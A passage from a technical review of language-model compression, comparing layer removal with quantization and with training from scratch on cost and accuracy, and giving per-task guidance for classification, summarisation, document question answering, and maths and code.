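The last two rows understate what heavy retraining can achieve, because those public models lack NVIDIA's alignment training. With the aligned versions' GSM8K scores, a correct answer would cost 0.62 times the original price from the model with half its layers and 0.64 times from the narrow one. Removing layers can therefore save money even on mathematics for an organisation that can afford such training and has enough traffic to recoup the expense.

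A pruned model can be fairly compared with a model of the same architecture trained from scratch, because the two run equally fast. Xu and colleagues trained a parent model the size of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens of web text, removed half its layers, and retrained the rest on 50 billion more. The pruned model averaged 64.4% on eight multiple-choice tests. A model of the same shape trained from random weights on only the last 50 billion tokens averaged 60.7%, but one trained on all 250 billion averaged 66.2%. Training the small model on all the tokens therefore raised its average more than inheriting the parent's weights did.

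Few users face that choice, since someone else has already paid to train the parent model. Released models were trained on far more than 200 billion tokens, so a pruned copy benefits from more training. The tests don't measure written answers, and no study appears to compare pruned and freshly trained models on mathematics or code at equal speed. A practical substitute is to include a released model of similar size as a baseline. There is no reason to prune if that model beats the pruned one at the same measured speed.

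### Rules by use

Compression can affect safety, fairness and privacy as well as cost and accuracy. Across 17 compressed models, von Rad and colleagues found no significant correlation between retained performance and retained safety, fairness or privacy. An application that depends on any of these three needs separate tests for it, regardless of the rules below.

**Classification** is the task best suited to layer removal. The output is a single label, so the model spends most of its time reading the input, which is faster with fewer layers. Removing up to a quarter of the layers is reasonable after recovery training, if chance-adjusted retention on the user's own labels stays above the relative cost per token and mistakes do little harm. Quantization should be tried first, though. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, the 8-bit Llama kept 97% of its score on multiple-choice knowledge tests,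 more than pruned models of similar speed usually keep.

Summarisation holds up when about 10% of layers are removed. Llama kept 96% of its XSum score with three layers removed, and 79% with six. Which layers are removed matters more than how many, since performance collapsed after deleting just the two deepest. Longer summaries need a separate test of faithfulness to the source.

**Question answering with documents** gains most from the smaller attention cache that layer removal produces, because the prompts are long. Quantizing only the weights doesn't shrink that cache. The evidence on accuracy is limited. The smart-home models usually lost little at 10% removal, but their prompts were much shorter than 64,000 tokens. About 10% is a sensible limit until the evaluator has tested the pruned model at the real prompt length, including on questions that the documents don't answer.

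Layer removal is poorly suited to mathematics and code. With ordinary recovery training, it saved between 0 and 4% on GSM8K, and every deletion increased the compute needed to produce a correct program. An 8-bit model is a better first choice, followed by a smaller released model. Users of reasoning models shouldn't remove layers unless they can show, at the full thinking budget, that accuracy hasn't fallen and answers haven't grown longer.
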